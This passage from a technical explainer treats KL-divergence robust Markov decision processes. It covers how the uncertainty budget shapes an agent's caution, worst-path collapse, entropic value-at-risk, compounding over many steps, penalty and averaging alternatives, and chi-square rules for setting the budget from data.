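The approximation also does not depend on whether the large deviations are above or below the mean. A second gamble, which pays 8 with probability 0.9 and 18 with probability 0.1, has the same mean and variance as the first, both 9, so it gets the same approximate value of 7.66 at δ = 0.1. But it never pays less than 8, and its exact robust value is 8.01. Lam's expansion contains a further term, δ/3 times the third central moment divided by the variance, that corrects for most of this difference. The term lowers the value of a gamble with a rare disaster and raises that of one with a rare prize. Adding it changes the approximation to 7.39 for the first gamble and 7.92 for the second.

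For a normal distribution, the formula is exact at every budget. If V has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the bracket in the dual is μ − σ²/(2β) − βδ. Its maximum is μ − σ√(2δ), reached at β = σ/√(2δ). Hu and Hong show that the worst-case model is also normal, with a lower mean and the same variance, and the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) gives the corresponding result for several variables at once. A budget of 0.5 lowers the mean by one standard deviation, and a budget of 2 lowers it by two. The worst-case value keeps falling without limit as the budget grows, because a normal distribution has no lowest outcome.

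As with the reward ball, the penalty depends on how much outcomes vary, not on how well the designer knows the model. Part of the agent's caution is therefore ordinary risk aversion, which may be unrelated to errors in the model.

Some reward distributions have no finite worst case. Hu and Hong prove that if a cost has a heavy tail, meaning that large losses become rarer more slowly than exponentially, its worst-case average is infinite at any positive budget. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that rewards lie between 0 and a known maximum. A designer working with heavy-tailed losses, such as those from insurance claims or markets, needs to cap them. Without a cap, the robust value computed from logs will be finite only because the logs contain a finite number of losses, and it will tend to fall as larger losses appear.

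### When the update stops using probabilities

At δ = log 10, the adversary in the example can make the bad state certain. The same calculation works for any event A. Let the adversary rule out everything outside A and keep the relative probabilities inside it, so that P(s′) = P0(s′)/P0(A) for each state in A. Then P/P0 equals 1/P0(A) wherever P is positive, and

KL(P‖P0) = log(1/P0(A)) = −log P0(A).

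This divergence is at most δ exactly when P0(A) ≥ e^(−δ). No other distribution that makes A certain has a smaller divergence, because spreading the probability differently inside A can only increase it. The adversary can therefore put all the probability on A exactly when A's nominal probability is at least e^(−δ).

Now let A be the set of next states with the lowest value. Once δ reaches −log P0(A), the update uses that lowest value and no longer depends on the probabilities. Hu and Hong give this same threshold as the exact point where the optimal multiplier in their dual becomes zero.

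*Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* states the result for a whole table of state-action pairs in its Lemma 3.7. If δ ≥ log(1/p_min), where p_min is the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal model, then the adversary puts all the probability on the worst possible next state for every pair. The proof uses the dual. Keep only the worst state's term in E0[exp(−V/β)], and let V_min be its value and p its nominal probability. Every β then gives a result of at most V_min + β(log(1/p) − δ). Since p is at least p_min, the bracket is zero or negative, so the robust value can't exceed V_min. It can't be lower either, because no possible next state is worth less. The Bellman equation becomes

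Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ min over s′ with P0(s′ | s, a) > 0 of max_b Q(s′, b).

The update no longer depends on δ or any probability. In this worst-path regime, the agent maximises the lowest total reward that could occur. To learn the transitions, it only needs to find out which next states are possible.

The lemma's threshold is the budget at which collapse is certain everywhere. Many updates collapse at much smaller budgets, because each update's threshold depends on the nominal probability of its own worst next state. If p_min is 0.0001, the lemma applies from δ ≈ 9.2, but every update whose worst next state has a nominal probability of at least 10% has already collapsed at about 2.3. When the nominal model consists of observed frequencies from n trials per state-action pair, no positive frequency is below 1/n. Any budget of log n or more, about 4.6 for 100 trials, therefore puts the whole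 agent in the worst-path regime.

After collapse, a rare disaster counts as much as a common one. The table compares three actions, each of which leads to a state worth 0 with the probability shown and otherwise to a state worth 10.

| Budget δ | 10% disaster | 1% disaster | 0.1% disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.00 | 9.90 | 9.99 |
| 0.1 | 7.43 | 9.19 | 9.63 |
| 1 | 3.11 | 6.43 | 7.79 |
| log 10 ≈ 2.30 | 0 | 3.59 | 5.68 |
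| log 100 ≈ 4.61 | 0 | 0 | 2.52 |
| log 1,000 ≈ 6.91 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At δ = 7 all three actions tie, so if the 10% action pays 0.01 more immediately, the agent will choose it over one that is a hundred times safer. Raising the budget to make the agent safer can therefore make it accept much more danger for a trivial gain. The same agent will also prefer a sure 0.01 to a 99.9% chance of 10.

Hu and Hong prove a general version of this tie. Suppose the only goal is to minimise the probability of failure, and let v be the lowest nominal failure probability among the options. If δ is below −log v, minimising the worst-case probability selects the same options as minimising the nominal one. If δ is at least −log v, every option has a worst-case failure probability of 1, so they all tie. A budget can therefore improve decisions only where the options also differ in their rewards or possible outcomes.

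A designer may instead require the failure probability to stay below 10% for every distribution in the ball. Hu and Hong calculate that the nominal failure probability must then be as low as 1.66% at δ = 0.1 and less than two in a million at δ = 1. An agent with a budget of 1 may therefore have to reject every useful action, even though that budget doesn't look extreme.

The adversary needs a much smaller budget to eliminate a rare good outcome than to make a rare disaster certain. Suppose an action usually leads to a state worth 0 but has a 10% chance of reaching one worth 1,000. The worst state has a nominal probability of 0.9, so the adversary can put all the probability on it once δ reaches −log 0.9 ≈ 0.105. The agent then values the action at 0, however large the prize. At the same budget, the adversary can only raise a 10% risk of disaster to about 26%. In general, the agent ignores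 a chance u of reaching anything better than the worst state once δ reaches −log(1−u). This threshold is close to u when u is small, so a budget of about 0.01 is enough to erase a 1% chance of a large gain.

This matters most in tasks where progress depends on occasional successes, such as drug screening or searching for a faulty part. In these tasks, an agent may reject its most valuable actions at a budget that seems modest to a designer who considers only disasters. The designer should therefore calculate the collapse threshold for actions whose value comes from a rare success, as well as for dangerous ones.

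### Reading the budget as a tail level

The robust value of a single step is also a known risk measure. Ahmadi-Javid introduced it in *Entropic Value‐at‐Risk* (2012), as the tightest bound that the Chernoff inequality, an exponential bound on tail probabilities, gives for two older measures. For a quantity the agent wants to be high, the value-at-risk at level α is roughly the value that outcomes fall below with probability α. The conditional value-at-risk is the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes. The entropic value-at-risk (EVaR) at the same level is

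EVaR_α(V) = min over P with KL(P‖P0) ≤ −log α of E_P[V].

This is the adversary's problem with δ = −log α, so a budget δ corresponds to a tail level α = e^(−δ). At α = 1, the budget is 0 and the measure is the ordinary mean. As α approaches 0, the measure approaches the worst possible outcome. *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) uses this equivalence to recast the question of how cautious an agent should be as how large its ambiguity set should be. Like the KL ball, the measure ignores states with zero nominal probability, as *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) points out.

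For rewards, *RASR* (2022) gives the order EVaR ≤ conditional value-at-risk ≤ value-at-risk at the same level. The first inequality follows from the collapse argument, because an adversary with a budget of −log α can put all the probability on the worst fraction α of outcomes, which gives the conditional value-at-risk. It can usually do more damage by reweighting all the outcomes. So an agent with budget δ is at least as cautious as one that plans for the average of the worst fraction e^(−δ) of outcomes, and often much more cautious.

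The table uses the gamble worth 10 or 0 again. Its last column gives the share of worst outcomes whose average equals the robust value.

| Budget δ | Tail level e^(−δ) | Average of that tail | Robust value | Tail with the same average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 8.99 | 8.55 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 8.89 | 7.43 | 39% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 8.35 | 5.05 | 20% |
| 1 | 37% | 7.28 | 3.11 | 15% |
| 2 | 14% | 2.61 | 0.49 | 10.5% |

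At δ = 0.1, the agent values this gamble as if it were planning on the worst 39% of outcomes, even though the formula α = e^(−δ) gives a tail of 90%, which sounds almost risk-neutral. The last column is easier to explain to whoever approves the budget, but it depends on the gamble, so it has to be calculated for each action that matters.

Under the nominal model, the probability that the next state is worth less than the robust value is at most the tail level, e^(−δ). Hu and Hong prove an equivalent result for constraints and suggest using it as a rough guide to which budgets are reasonable. A tail level of 5% corresponds to δ ≈ 3.0, and 1% to δ ≈ 4.6.

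These numbers are risky defaults. A designer used to 5% significance levels might choose δ = 3, but at that budget the agent treats the worst outcome as certain if its nominal probability is 10%, and as about 77% likely if its nominal probability is 1%. The 5% is also calculated assuming the nominal model is correct. It isn't the probability that the model is wrong, so choosing δ = 3 doesn't give 95% confidence that the real environment lies inside the ball.

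## Why caution accumulates over many steps, and ways to restrain the adversary

A rectangular set gives the adversary a new budget of δ at every step, so a budget that does little harm in one update can make the agent plan for a very different environment over a whole task. Designers can lower δ or restrain the adversary in some other way.

### The budget renews at every step

The chain rule for KL divergence shows how the changes add up. Let P and P0 now be distributions over whole paths, meaning sequences of T transitions. The probability of a path is the product of its step probabilities, so the logarithm in the divergence splits into a sum:

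KL(P‖P0) = sum over the T steps of E_P[ KL(next-state distribution under P ‖ next-state distribution under P0) ]

If no step exceeds δ, the whole path can't exceed Tδ. With δ = 0.1 and 100 steps, the limit is 10 nats.

Suppose a machine earns 1 per step until it fails, and its nominal chance of failure is 1% per step, so its expected life is 100 steps. At δ = 0.1, the adversary can raise the failure chance to about 8%, which cuts the expected life to about 12 steps. The chance of getting through 100 steps without a failure falls from 37% to about 0.02%. With a discount factor of 0.99, the machine's value drops from 50 to 11.

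The adversary uses only about 1.24 of the 10 nats here. The chain rule averages under P, so it counts only the steps that the machine survives to take, which are 12.4 steps at 0.1 nats each. If the adversary had a single budget of 0.1 nats for the machine's whole life, it could raise the failure chance only to 1.6% per step, and the expected life would be 62 steps.

Renewing the adversary's budget at every step also keeps good and bad luck from averaging out. Suppose a shop's daily profits are independent and normally distributed, with a mean and standard deviation of 1. Over 100 days, the expected total is 100 and its standard deviation is only 10, because good and bad days partly cancel. With a single budget of 0.1 nats for the whole period, an adversary can lower the expected total to 95.5. With 0.1 nats per day, it can lower each day's mean by 0.447, which reduces the expected total to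 55.3.

The length of a step therefore matters as much as δ. Take a hazard with a 1% chance of striking in an hour, and let δ be 0.1:

- If the agent decides once an hour, the adversary can raise the hourly risk to 8%.
- If it decides every half hour, the worst case is 12%.
- If it decides 100 times an hour, with a nominal risk of 0.01% each time, the worst case is 90%.

The physical hazard is the same in all three cases. Dividing δ by the number of steps brings the last figure back to about 8%. An engineer who shortens the control interval and keeps the old δ makes the agent much more cautious, perhaps without noticing.

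### Later losses make earlier risks look worse

In the robust Bellman equation, pessimism about later states also lowers the values of earlier ones. Suppose a sheltered state is worth a sure 10, while an exposed state leads to 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1. One step earlier, a short route leads to the sheltered state with probability 0.9 and to the exposed state with probability 0.1. Under the nominal model, the exposed state is worth 9, which is 1 less than the sheltered one, and the short route is worth 9.9.

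At δ = 0.1, the exposed state's value falls to 7.43, which widens the gap between the two states from 1 to 2.57. With this wider gap, the adversary lowers the short route's value to about 9.34 by raising the chance of reaching the exposed state from 10% to 26%. If the adversary could act at only one of the two steps, the route would be worth 9.74.

Suppose the agent can also take a detour that loses 0.5 but always reaches the sheltered state. An agent facing a one-step adversary takes the short route, but the fully robust agent takes the detour, giving up 0.5 to avoid a 1% chance of losing 10, an expected loss of 0.1. The effect can be stronger if the earlier step has several possible outcomes, because the adversary also puts more of its budget on the exposed state when the gap is wider.

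Pessimism can also narrow the gaps between states' values. In the machine example, a working machine's value falls towards the failed machine's value of zero. The feedback is strongest when some later states are much riskier than others, because the adversary then lowers their values by different amounts.

### A fixed adversary and a changing one

One possible explanation for this caution is that the adversary can change the environment at every step, which real environments usually don't do. A fixed, or static, adversary picks one model before the task begins and keeps it. A changing, or dynamic, adversary may pick a new distribution on every visit to a state, based on everything that has happened so far.

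For a rectangular set and a stationary policy, which always treats the same state the same way, both adversaries do the same damage. Grand-Clément proves this by showing that once the policy is fixed, the adversary faces an MDP of its own, whose states are the agent's state-action pairs and whose actions are the distributions in each ball. An MDP of this kind has an optimal policy that doesn't change over time, so the adversary gains nothing by varying its choice. In the machine example, its best plan is an 8% failure chance at every step.

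Making the adversary keep one model therefore doesn't make a rectangular robust policy less cautious, and neither does limiting how fast the model can change. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (2024) limits how much the environment may change between steps, but an adversary that never changes its model satisfies any such limit, so with (s,a)-rectangular sets the restricted problem still shares a solution with the original one. The limit may still help in training. In the paper's experiments, policies trained with it outperformed those from two other robust methods, M2TD3 and RARL, even in tests without the limit.

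Fixed and changing adversaries can have different effects when the policy uses its history. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP* (Ganguly and Ghosh, 2025) studies agents that must also keep a second total, such as a safety score, above a threshold. The best action may then depend on how much of the score the agent has already collected, and a changing adversary can also respond to that amount. The paper gives an example of a policy that exactly meets its threshold against a fixed adversary but misses it against a changing one. A designer with such a constraint must specify which adversary the guarantee covers. A guarantee against the changing adversary also holds against every fixed model in the set, though it may be stricter than necessary.

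They can also differ when the set isn't rectangular. In an example from Grand-Clément, an agent moves between two states and earns 1 whenever it stays in the same state. From either state, it goes to the first state with the same unknown probability p. An adversary that can change p at each step alternates between 0 and 1, so the agent always switches states and earns nothing. If the adversary must keep p fixed, then at γ = 0.9 it can't push the return below about 5, half the maximum.

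### When one cause drives many states

That example depends on a shared cause, which a rectangular set ignores. Consider a ferry that crosses a channel and returns. On each leg the wind blows from the east or the west with equal probability, so the expected number of legs with a headwind is 1 per round trip. If a west wind becomes more likely on both legs, the chance of a headwind rises on one leg and falls by the same amount on the other, so the expected number is still 1. A rectangular adversary with δ = 0.1 can raise the chance of a headwind to 72% on each leg, which increases the expected number to 1.44.

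The error is smaller if the shared cause hurts in every state. If a wet floor makes a robot slip more in every room, the worst case is wet floors throughout, and letting the adversary choose separately for each room makes it little worse. Before adopting a more complicated uncertainty set, a designer can check whether the main source of uncertainty helps in some states and hurts in others.

*Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) lists shared parameters and joint confidence regions as natural sources of coupled sets. A joint confidence region limits the estimation errors in all states together, so it can exclude models in which every estimate is wrong in the worst direction at once. However, problems with coupled sets have no general step-by-step solution.

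The smallest rectangular set containing a coupled set still gives a valid guarantee. It includes every model in the coupled set, so a policy's worst-case value over the rectangular set is a lower bound on its value in the coupled problem. The bound may be loose, but the designer can compute it.

### Limiting the number of deviations

In *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012) object that the usual uncertainty set lets every parameter take its worst value at the same time, which rarely happens in practice. They instead let the environment depart from the nominal model at most D times. With D = 0 this is ordinary planning, and with D equal to the number of steps it is the usual robust problem.

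They also give a rule for choosing D. If each of 100 steps deviates independently with probability 2%, the expected number of deviations is 2. By their bound, there will be at most 6 with probability at least 95%, whereas the rectangular adversary can deviate at all 100 steps.

The agent can solve this problem by working backwards, if it keeps track of d, the number of deviations left:

V(s, d) = max over actions of the smaller of (a) the nominal value with d left and (b) the worst value in the set with d − 1 left

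When d reaches 0, only the nominal value remains. The table compares this adversary with the others in the machine example. Here the adversary can deviate six times over the machine's life, using up to 0.1 nats each time, and it does the most harm by using all six deviations immediately.

| Adversary's budget | Worst-case expected life | Expected nats used |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 steps | 0 |
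| 0.1 nats at each of six steps | 65 steps | 0.49 |
| 0.1 nats for the whole life | 62 steps | 0.10 |
| 0.1 nats at every step | 12 steps | 1.24 |

With the whole-life budget, the adversary does slightly more harm than with six deviations, while using about a fifth as many nats. For small changes, the divergence grows with the square of the change, so many small changes do more damage per nat than a few large ones. A limit on the number of deviations fits rare shocks better than slow drift. For drift, Mannor and colleagues propose a version in which a small deviation uses only a fraction of the allowance.

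The table needs D + 1 copies of each state, so the added computation is modest. The agent must also see each deviation after it happens, which is a harder requirement to meet. Mannor and colleagues say it can do this when there is an outside signal, such as a storm or a market crash, or when the outcome would be very unlikely under the nominal model. In their simulation, a shop normally expects 10 customers a day, and a deviation is a rush of 20. With D set near the expected number of rushes, the policy did about as well as one that knew how often rushes occurred, and better than both the nominal policy and the fully robust one.

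A KL ball rarely provides such clear evidence. The adversary can't add new outcomes, so no single transition can prove a deviation. A machine will usually survive the next step whether its chance of failure is 1% or 8%. Grand-Clément raises a related objection, asking how an agent that sees only states could know which distribution produced them. If the agent can't observe deviations, it faces the version in which the adversary fixes in advance which states deviate. Mannor and colleagues prove that this version is NP-hard in general, even when each state's set is just a line segment between two points. It is tractable if only the rewards are uncertain.

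That exception relies on randomised policies. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke, 2024) shows that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even with two time periods and one final reward that may deviate. In its example, randomising between two actions guarantees an expected reward of ½, while every deterministic policy has a worst case of 0. The paper notes that randomising may still be unacceptable in hospitals, where choosing treatments at random raises questions of liability, and in self-driving cars, whose movements pedestrians need to predict.

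The rule for choosing D also assumes that deviations are independent, which is reasonable for occasional shocks but not for a lasting change in the environment. If the deployed machine has a worse bearing than the tested one, every step deviates, and an agent that planned for six deviations isn't protected. The plain rectangular set describes that case better.

### Factor models and per-state sets

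Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, tie states together through a small number of shared distributions called factors. Each state-action pair mixes the factors in fixed, known proportions. The adversary changes the factors, so making one worse also harms every state that uses it. They assume that the adversary chooses each factor independently of the others, which gives them an efficient algorithm and a deterministic optimal policy. In two numerical examples, their policy had better worst-case and nominal rewards than a policy computed for an s-rectangular set.

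Grand-Clément's later notes show that the coupling itself can't explain this improvement. The worst value at a pair (s, a) is a weighted sum over factors:

sum over factors i of (weight of i at s, a) × min over allowed w_i of E_{w_i}[V]

If rewards don't depend on the next state, the worst choice of each factor is the same for every state-action pair, because V is the same function of the next state everywhere. An adversary allowed to choose separately for each pair would choose the same factors, so every stationary policy has exactly the same worst-case value under the factor set as under the smallest (s,a)-rectangular set containing it. The gains in the experiments must therefore come from the size and shape of the sets compared. If rewards do depend on the next state, even evaluating one policy is NP-hard with a single factor.

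Independent factors don't help with the ferry either. The outbound and return legs lead to different places, so they need different factors, but one wind distribution would have to control both. That would violate the algorithm's assumption that the factors are independent.

Per-state, or s-rectangular, sets restrain the adversary in another way. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that neither this family nor the family of sets with independent factors contains the other. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) favours s-rectangular sets for inventory problems, for the same reason as Li and colleagues.

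However, sharing a limit across actions doesn't stop the adversary's budget from renewing at every step. The machine has only one action, so its expected life is 12 steps under either structure. An s-rectangular set is therefore unlikely to help much when an agent is too cautious because its tasks are long. The optimal policy may also have to randomise, which raises the same practical objections as before. Speed is less of an obstacle than it was, as Ho and colleagues report solving these problems several orders of magnitude faster than a leading commercial solver.

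### A price per nat in place of a limit

The adversary's budget can be replaced by a price. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent made this approach well known in their work on decisions under model uncertainty. Instead of stopping the adversary at δ, the designer charges it β for every nat it uses. When rewards are known, the update becomes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) − γβ log E0[ exp(−max_b Q(s′, b)/β) ]

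This is the earlier dual formula with β fixed and the −βδ term removed. The agent no longer has to search for β at each update, and the update is still a γ-contraction. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) derives both forms and equates the penalty form with entropic risk, a standard measure of risk aversion. According to Ou and Bi, Osogami had already made this connection in 2012 by showing that maximising an expected exponential utility is equivalent to solving a robust MDP with a KL penalty.

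A fixed price makes caution depend on the stakes. Return to the gamble worth 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. At β = 8.8 the adversary raises the failure chance to about 26%, exactly as it does with a limit of 0.1 nats. The two forms differ once the prize changes:

| Value of success | Failure chance, limit of 0.1 nats | Failure chance, price of 8.8 per nat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 11% |
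| 10 | 26% | 26% |
| 100 | 26% | over 99.9% |

An agent trained with a penalty β therefore nearly ignores small risks, which removes much of the caution that builds up over many small fluctuations. A very large loss, however, can make it treat a 10% risk as certain. Unlike δ, β has the same units as the rewards. If someone changes the rewards from dollars to cents without multiplying β by 100, the policy may change completely.

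*Robust Markov Decision Processes without Model Estimation* (2023) proves that, for any given starting distribution, each hard limit δ has a penalty β that gives the same optimal value, and each β has a matching δ. The match depends on the problem, so a designer can't reuse a conversion from one problem in another. Even when the overall values match, the two agents may be cautious in different states.

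The penalty form handles long tasks more consistently. In a task of fixed length without discounting, applying the penalty at each step gives

−β log E0[ exp(−total reward/β) ],

which depends only on the distribution of the total. Dividing an hour into 100 steps leaves it unchanged. Grand-Clément notes that a risk measure applied step by step generally lacks this property and that, under fairly general conditions, the entropic measure is the only one that has it. Discounting breaks the exact equality, because each step then discounts the adversary's later payments as well as the rewards. *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs* (2023) still proves that, for a stationary policy, a penalised robust problem and the matching risk-sensitive one have the same values.

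With the penalty weight β, the designer can also set one budget for a whole path. Grand-Clément shows that this is the same as applying the entropic value-at-risk to the total reward, and says the resulting constraints across states and periods are typically difficult to optimise over. For a task of fixed length without discounting, a simpler method is to find the best policy for each of several values of β, subtract β times the path budget from that policy's value, and keep the policy with the highest result. This works because the policy and β are both chosen by maximising, so the order doesn't matter. Each value of β requires a full planning run.

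Lowering δ in the plain set is a good substitute for a path budget when risk is spread evenly across steps. In the machine example, a limit of 0.0016 nats per step gives the same worst case as 0.1 nats for the whole life, with a failure chance of 1.6% and an expected life of 62 steps. The substitute fails when the danger is concentrated in a few steps. Suppose 99 steps of a task are completely safe and one has a 10% chance of disaster. A path budget of 0.1 nats lets the adversary raise that chance to 26%, but dividing the budget evenly leaves 0.001 nats for the dangerous step, enough to reach only about 11%. A task with a few critical moments therefore needs a path budget or a larger δ at those moments.

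A hard limit and a penalty also give different guarantees. A hard limit gives the same lower bound on expected return for every environment in the set, but no bound outside it. In the undiscounted task, a penalty gives a lower bound for every environment, equal to the penalised value minus β times the KL divergence (in nats) of the environment's path distribution from the nominal one. This bound weakens gradually as the divergence grows, but it is harder to explain as a list of conditions under which the agent is safe.

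### Averaging over plausible models

The designer can also drop the adversary and choose the policy with the highest average return over plausible models, weighted by how likely each one seems. Suppose the designer gives 90% weight to a model in which the machine has a 1% chance of failing at each step, and 10% weight to one in which that chance is 8%. The average expected life is about 91 steps, compared with 12 under the adversary that renews its budget.

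This assumes that one model holds for the whole task. If a new model is drawn independently at every step, Grand-Clément shows that only the average transition probabilities matter, so the agent is doing ordinary planning with an averaged model. The machine then has a 1.7% chance of failing at each step and an expected life of about 59 steps.

When the model stays fixed, the agent can learn which model it is in. After 30 steps without a failure, the weight on the 8% model falls from 10% to about 1%, and the agent may then accept work that it would have refused at the start. A stationary robust policy never adjusts in this way, because it treats a state the same no matter how many steps have passed without a failure.

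*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) tests this idea on agents that learn from fixed datasets. In its simplest example, the agent chooses between two slot-machine arms 100 times. The data show that one arm pays half the time and contain nothing about the other. An agent with a large enough penalty for uncertainty always plays the familiar arm. The averaging agent tries the unfamiliar one briefly and then settles on whichever looks better. It earns slightly less than the cautious agent if the unfamiliar arm is worse and clearly more if that arm is better.

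They then compare their algorithm, NEUBAY, with cautious methods on 33 benchmark datasets. Overall, it performed about as well as the leading methods, and it set new best results on 7 datasets. On realistic tasks, it did best with low-quality data and with medium-quality data of moderate coverage. Most of the cautious methods penalise unfamiliar actions and don't use KL balls. The results therefore support averaging as an alternative to pessimism in general, but they don't show how it compares with robust Q-learning at a well-chosen δ.

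Averaging is also much harder to compute. Finding the best policy for two equally weighted models is already NP-hard. Ni and colleagues approximate the range of plausible models with a collection of learned ones and train an agent with long-term memory. Without a penalty, the agent tends to overestimate the value of actions missing from the data. Their method reduces this overestimation by running long simulations, often 64 to 512 steps, and stopping them when the learned models disagree too much. A designer with a small Q-table would have to replace most of the training system to use this method.

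Defenders of robust sets mainly object that an average provides no lower bound. A policy can score well by doing slightly better in 99 models, even if it does disastrously in one. The weights may also be little more than guesses if deployment differs from anything in the data. Learning by trial can also be dangerous. In the slot-machine example a bad choice loses one small reward, but an agent that tries an unfamiliar setting on a real machine may wreck it before learning anything useful.

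## Setting the budget to cover sampling error

If sampling error is the only concern, a designer can calculate δ from the number of observations. The usual formula is designed to make the KL ball contain the true distribution with 95% confidence, but a much smaller budget is often enough for good decisions.

### The chi-square recipe

Suppose a state-action pair has k possible outcomes and the log contains N observations of it. The standard recipe is

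δ = (chi-square quantile with k − 1 degrees of freedom) / (2N).

A chi-square variable with d degrees of freedom is the sum of d squared independent standard normal variables. If P is the true distribution and P0 the observed frequencies, then 2N × KL(P‖P0) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom when N is large. There are k − 1 degrees rather than k because the k probabilities must sum to 1. A ball whose radius is the 95% quantile of this distribution divided by 2N therefore contains the true distribution in about 95% of datasets. Iyengar brought this method to robust dynamic programming. *Robust Solutions of Optimization Problems Affected by Uncertain Probabilities* (Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues, 2011) gave it for a wide family of divergences. The formula is the same for both directions of KL because KL(P‖P0) and KL(P0‖P) are nearly equal when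 P and P0 are close.

With three outcomes, 55 observations and 95% confidence, the quantile is 5.99, so δ = 5.99/110 ≈ 0.054. An adversary with that budget can raise a 10% chance of failure to 21%. For three outcomes, the formula simplifies to δ = −ln(1 − confidence)/N.

The budget can be smaller if the designer knows more about how the outcomes arise. Ben-Tal and colleagues show that when a model with d parameters generates the k probabilities, d replaces k − 1. For a shop with 78 possible stock levels, knowing that demand follows a one-parameter distribution reduces the required quantile from 98.5 to 3.84. The smaller budget is justified only to the extent that the model is accurate.

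The 95% coverage is a large-sample approximation, and actual coverage can be far lower in small samples. An outcome with a true probability of 1.2% is missing from about half of all samples of 55, and the ball KL(P‖P0) ≤ δ then excludes the true distribution at every δ. *On Over-Conservatism Under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (2026), which concerns robust planning, sets its radius by bootstrap instead. It draws many new samples from the observed frequencies, computes KL(new sample‖observed frequencies) for each, and sets the radius to the quantile of these values at the chosen confidence level. This avoids the large-sample formula, but it still can't account for missing outcomes, because the new samples contain only outcomes that are in the log. It also reverses the direction of the divergence, since the observed frequencies stand in for the true distribution and each new sample for the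 estimate. In the usual direction, the divergence would be infinite whenever a new sample missed a logged outcome, which happens more than a third of the time for an outcome logged once.

### What counts as an observation

N is the number of observations of one state-action pair, so a large log can still leave some pairs with large budgets. Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a machine that wears out over ten states. An operator who dislikes risk replaces the machine early, so the log contains little data on old machines however long it runs. To address this, they put uncertainty sets around the Q-values instead of the transitions, and size each set to cover a chosen share of the plausible values.

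The recipe also assumes independent observations. Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, derive a correction for dependent data when the aim is to bound an expected value. It multiplies the budget by the ratio of the long-run variance to the ordinary variance, where the long-run variance includes the covariances between observations. If each observation has a correlation of 0.5 with the next, 0.25 with the one after and so on, the ratio is 3. The 55 observations are then as informative as about 18 independent ones, and δ has to triple. In a true MDP, repeated visits to the same state-action pair give independent draws of the next state. In real logs, the draws are often dependent, for instance when a spell of bad weather affects a whole week of transitions.

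A designer who can still collect data can choose the radius δ first and then calculate how many observations it requires. With three outcomes, a δ of 0.01 at 95% confidence requires about 300 observations of each state-action pair. *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* (2026) explains that, for general state spaces, a larger radius at a fixed sample size gives more confidence but a looser bound on the policy's error, and that improving both requires more data.

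### Covering every state-action pair at once

If each of 1,000 state-action pairs has its own 95% ball, about 50 of the balls will miss their true distributions. The usual guarantee assumes that the whole environment lies in the set, which is then almost certainly false. The standard fix is to divide the permitted error of 5% by the number of pairs. Each ball then needs 99.995% confidence, which raises the quantile for three outcomes from 5.99 to about 19.8 and δ from 0.054 to 0.18. With this larger budget, the adversary can raise a 10% chance of failure to 32%.

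The quantile rises slowly with the number of pairs, reaching only 33.6 for a million pairs. But a rectangular adversary can use the full budget at every pair, so a budget set to protect against one badly estimated pair in a thousand makes the agent plan as if all thousand were badly estimated.

Wiesemann and colleagues avoid this with a joint confidence region. For 1,000 pairs with three outcomes and 55 observations each, a KL version of that region limits the total divergence to about 19 nats, while separate balls of radius 0.18 allow 180. As with other coupled sets, though, the problem can no longer be solved step by step in general.

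### Covering one expected value

The number of possible next states increases the budget much more. With 78 of them, the 95% quantile for the whole distribution is about 98.5, so 55 observations give δ ≈ 0.90. But the Q-update uses only one number from that distribution, the expected value of the next state.

Lam (2016), in *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, shows that one degree of freedom is enough to bound one expected value, however many outcomes there are. The 95% quantile is then 3.84. The small-budget approximation explains why. The adversary lowers the mean by about √(2δ · variance), and with δ = 3.84/(2N) that becomes

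1.96 × (standard deviation) / √N,

which is the margin in an ordinary 95% confidence interval for a mean. By the same approximation, a quantile of 98.5 subtracts 9.9 standard errors.

Lam tested both versions by estimating the expected loss of a shop that orders 30 units. With 30 observations of demand, the range of expected losses over the ball with k − 1 degrees of freedom contained the true loss in 99.6% of runs when demand had five possible values, and in practically every run when it had ten or more. For the smaller ball, with one degree of freedom, the range contained the true loss in 94% to 95% of runs, close to the 95% target. The smaller ball often misses the true demand distribution, and always does if demand is continuous, so a ball can give a valid bound on a value without containing the true environment.

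A designer who needs only a lower bound on value can reduce the budget further. Duchi and colleagues show that a one-sided 95% bound requires only the 90% quantile (2.71) of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which gives δ ≈ 0.025 for 55 observations.

The table compares the options at 95% confidence and 55 observations per pair. Its last column assumes that the failure is the worst outcome and all the others are equally good. The numbers for 78 outcomes are only rough, because 55 observations are too few for the large-sample formula.

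| What the budget must cover | Quantile | δ | A 10% failure chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expected value | 3.84 | 0.035 | 19% |
| One distribution, 3 outcomes | 5.99 | 0.054 | 21% |
| One expected value at each of 1,000 pairs | 16.4 | 0.15 | 30% |
| 1,000 distributions, 3 outcomes each | 19.8 | 0.18 | 32% |
| One distribution, 78 outcomes | 98.5 | 0.90 | 65% |
| 1,000 distributions, 78 outcomes each | 135 | 1.2 | 76% |

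### When the value function comes from the same data

The quantile of 3.84 is correct for a value function fixed before anyone looked at the data. Q-learning computes the value function from the data, so the optimizer's curse applies and the expected values the agent relies on tend to be too high.

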